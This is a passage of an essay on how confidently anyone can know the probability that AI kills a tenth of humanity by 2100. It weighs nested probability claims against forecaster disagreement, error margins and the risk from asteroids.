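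*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* adds that probabilities in large systems often approach 0 or 1. For example, if 20 coins are fair, the probability that they all land heads is about one in a million. But if there is a 1 percent chance that they are all double-headed, that probability rises to slightly more than 1 percent. A sceptic about AI catastrophe can therefore reasonably assign it a tiny probability, but only if they are very sure that no common cause links the things that would have to go wrong.

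### Claims from narrow to wide

Some published claims about AI catastrophe are too vague to test. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what outcomes could be similarly bad and objects that "AI" is not a precise name for a hazard. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, it is unclear whether Ord's figure of 1 in 10 for "unaligned AI" includes a gradual handover of power to machines. Our speaker's event, in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity before 2100, is clearer, although people may disagree about whether AI "caused" the deaths in a war where both sides used it.

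The table shows whether someone would accept each claim, given their own estimate of this event's probability. For asteroids, it uses a rate that Ord and colleagues cite, roughly one large impact per billion years, which gives a probability of about 1 in 14 million by 2100.

| The probability is | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 percent | 2 percent | 20 percent | 70 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 20 percent | no | no | no | yes | no |
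| 10 to 30 percent | no | no | no | yes | no |
| 1 to 50 percent | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| above one in a million | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| neither 0 nor 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| greater than for a large asteroid | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The probability of catastrophe could be exactly 20 percent, but almost any change of method would produce a different number. If Carlsmith had put his third step at 45 percent instead of 40, his total would have been 5.8 percent instead of 5.1. To know an exact figure, someone would need a correct method that couldn't easily have given any other answer. Hardly anyone claims to have one, even among people who state exact figures.

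Suppose a speaker claims that the probability is *10 to 30 percent*, the true value is 20 percent, and the speaker's estimate comes from six steps. The claim leaves room for an upward error of only a factor of 1.5. If errors of up to two standard deviations could easily have happened, and the errors are independent, each step must be accurate to within about 9 percent of its value. A step of 60 percent would have to be right to within about 5 points. Carlsmith revised his estimate from 5 to over 10 percent within about a year. He may have had good reasons, but a change of that size makes such accuracy hard to believe.

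Some people would also reject this range as too high, and others as too low. In 2022, the median superforecaster gave this event a probability of about 2 percent, while some people who are very worried about AI give it well over 30 percent. Neither group is necessarily careless. A forecaster with a low estimate may think that societies usually notice dangers and respond before a tenth of humanity dies. One with a high estimate may think that people can't correct their mistakes once they have lost control of systems more capable than themselves. The speaker can know that the probability is between 10 and 30 percent only if neither argument could easily have persuaded them, or if any that could have would have been a worse guide than the argument they followed.

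The claim that the probability is *1 to 50 percent* holds up better. All three averages of the 42 people's answers fall inside this range, and so does the superforecasters' median. But even if the true value is about 7 percent, which leaves the most room on both sides, an error of slightly more than a factor of 7 would put an estimate outside the range. The earlier example, with six steps each uncertain by a factor of 1.5, allowed an error of a factor of 7.3, which is just enough to do that.

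Asking for answers in the form "1 in X" might also overturn the claim that the probability is between 1 and 50 percent, since such answers can be far below 1 percent. Someone who expects catastrophe unless governments restrict AI, and doesn't expect them to, will say that the upper limit is too low. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably say that nobody has good grounds for either limit. They remark that 15 percent is about a thousand times what they would call techno-optimistic, which suggests that an optimist's figure should be nearer 0.015 percent. A careful person might know that the probability is between 1 and 50 percent, but only if they have unusually good judgment and the true value is well away from both ends.

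The claim *above one in a million* can tolerate much larger errors. If the true value is 2 percent, an estimate built from six steps would have to be too low by a factor of more than five at every step to fall below one in a million. Ord and colleagues' formula also supports this claim. If the arguments for worry have even a 1 in 1,000 chance of being broadly right, and the risk would then be 1 percent, the total is at least 1 in 100,000.

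A sceptic can still deny the claim without taking an extreme view on any single point. If catastrophe requires six steps, each with a probability of 10 percent, its probability is one in a million, and a sceptic may think 10 percent is too high for some of the steps. But the sceptic's estimate is subject to the same errors. If each step has a probability of 15 percent instead, the result is more than 11 in a million. So a sceptic whose estimate is just below one in a million doesn't *know* that the probability is below one in a million.

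Other methods would give lower figures. Titotal extrapolates from over 13,000 terrorist attacks and gets a probability of 3 in a billion that terrorism will cause human extinction within 50 years. He advises readers not to take this seriously, because a slight curve in the trend could change the answer a thousandfold. Applying the same method to AI would probably give a tiny number too, but that number would apply to present systems, not the future ones people worry about. Someone who might easily have relied on this method needs a wider margin for error than someone who understands why it fails.

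The more serious challenge is Thorstad's view that the starting probability should be very low and that the arguments haven't raised it much. If he is right, the claim may be false, in which case no one can know it. If he is wrong, someone who has studied the arguments and has good reasons to reject his starting probability could plausibly know it. The claim doesn't depend on any one argument for worry, and it would still be true if most of the estimates behind it were a hundred times too high.

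Whether the probability of catastrophe is *neither 0 nor 1* depends on what the number describes. If the present state of the world already determines whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity, the chance is now either 0 or 1, and the claim is false. On Williamson's account, the evidential probability is 0 for anyone who knows that there won't be a catastrophe. A confident sceptic may claim to know this, just as we know that a marble dropped indoors won't pass through the floor. So the claim is true of a speaker's evidence only if what they know leaves both outcomes open. For most people it surely does, and hardly any change of method would alter that, apart from rounding a small number down to zero.

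The claim that the risk from AI is greater than the risk from asteroids can be known without knowing both probabilities well. Someone who has weighed a bag of flour knows that an elephant is heavier without weighing the elephant. The risk from a large asteroid by 2100 is about 1 in 14 million. The AI risk only has to exceed that figure, so the claim is weaker than "above one in a million" and easier to know. Even a forecaster who puts the risk from AI at only 0.38 percent puts it some 50,000 times higher than the asteroid risk.

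But a fair comparison has to use the same number of deaths for both dangers. Smaller asteroids hit the Earth more often, and some of them might kill a tenth of humanity. If such impacts are a thousand times as frequent, the risk by 2100 is about 1 in 14,000, and the claim becomes harder to know than "above one in a million". The asteroid risk also depends on whether we count attempts to deflect the asteroid, and Titotal notes that nobody can reliably estimate how well they would work. The claim is still plausible for anyone who can know that the risk from AI is above, say, 1 in 1,000. It would be false if the true risk from AI were one in a million, however poor the evidence for that figure was.

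### A good judge among many

People who have studied AI for years may object that other people's answers shouldn't widen their own margin. If you read the time from a working clock, you know it even if everyone else in the room is guessing. Similarly, someone with better methods could know that the probability is between 10 and 30 percent despite the disagreement.

The surveys don't rule out that one judge could know the probability is between 10 and 30 percent even though others disagree. The judge's answers would have to be stable and close to the true value, and their reasons would have to be better than those of the people who disagree. The judge wouldn't need to prove any of this, or even to know that they knew. But a forecaster who says 0.1 percent may be just as careful and stable, and just as sure that their own methods are better. If the judge knows that the probability is between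 10 and 30 percent, the forecaster doesn't know that it is below 1 percent. Since we can't test either of them on similar catastrophes, we can't tell from their confidence which one to believe.

The judge has a similar problem. Unless they can point to something like a specific mistake in the other person's argument, it is hard to see why they couldn't just as easily have made the same judgment.

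### What the wide claims are good for

Even if we can know the widest claims about the probability of catastrophe, some are more useful than others. Knowing that the probability is "neither 0 nor 1" is nearly useless, since that is true even if the probability is 10⁻⁴⁰. Knowing that it is "above one in a million" is more useful. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of losing a tenth of them amounts to 800 expected deaths, which is enough to justify some research and some precautions.

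A lower bound of one in a million isn't enough to settle the larger disputes. *Big Bang, Low Bar* considers the objection that if tiny probabilities of disaster mattered, people could use them to prohibit almost anything. It answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny, but this relies on the higher figures, which are harder to know. At 1 percent, the expected deaths rise to 8 million, and much more expensive measures begin to look reasonable. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that even a 1 percent risk would have drastic consequences for policy, which is why they object so strongly to using such figures. People who want to restrict AI development on these grounds usually need to claim a risk of about 1 percent, which is 10,000 times the lower bound.
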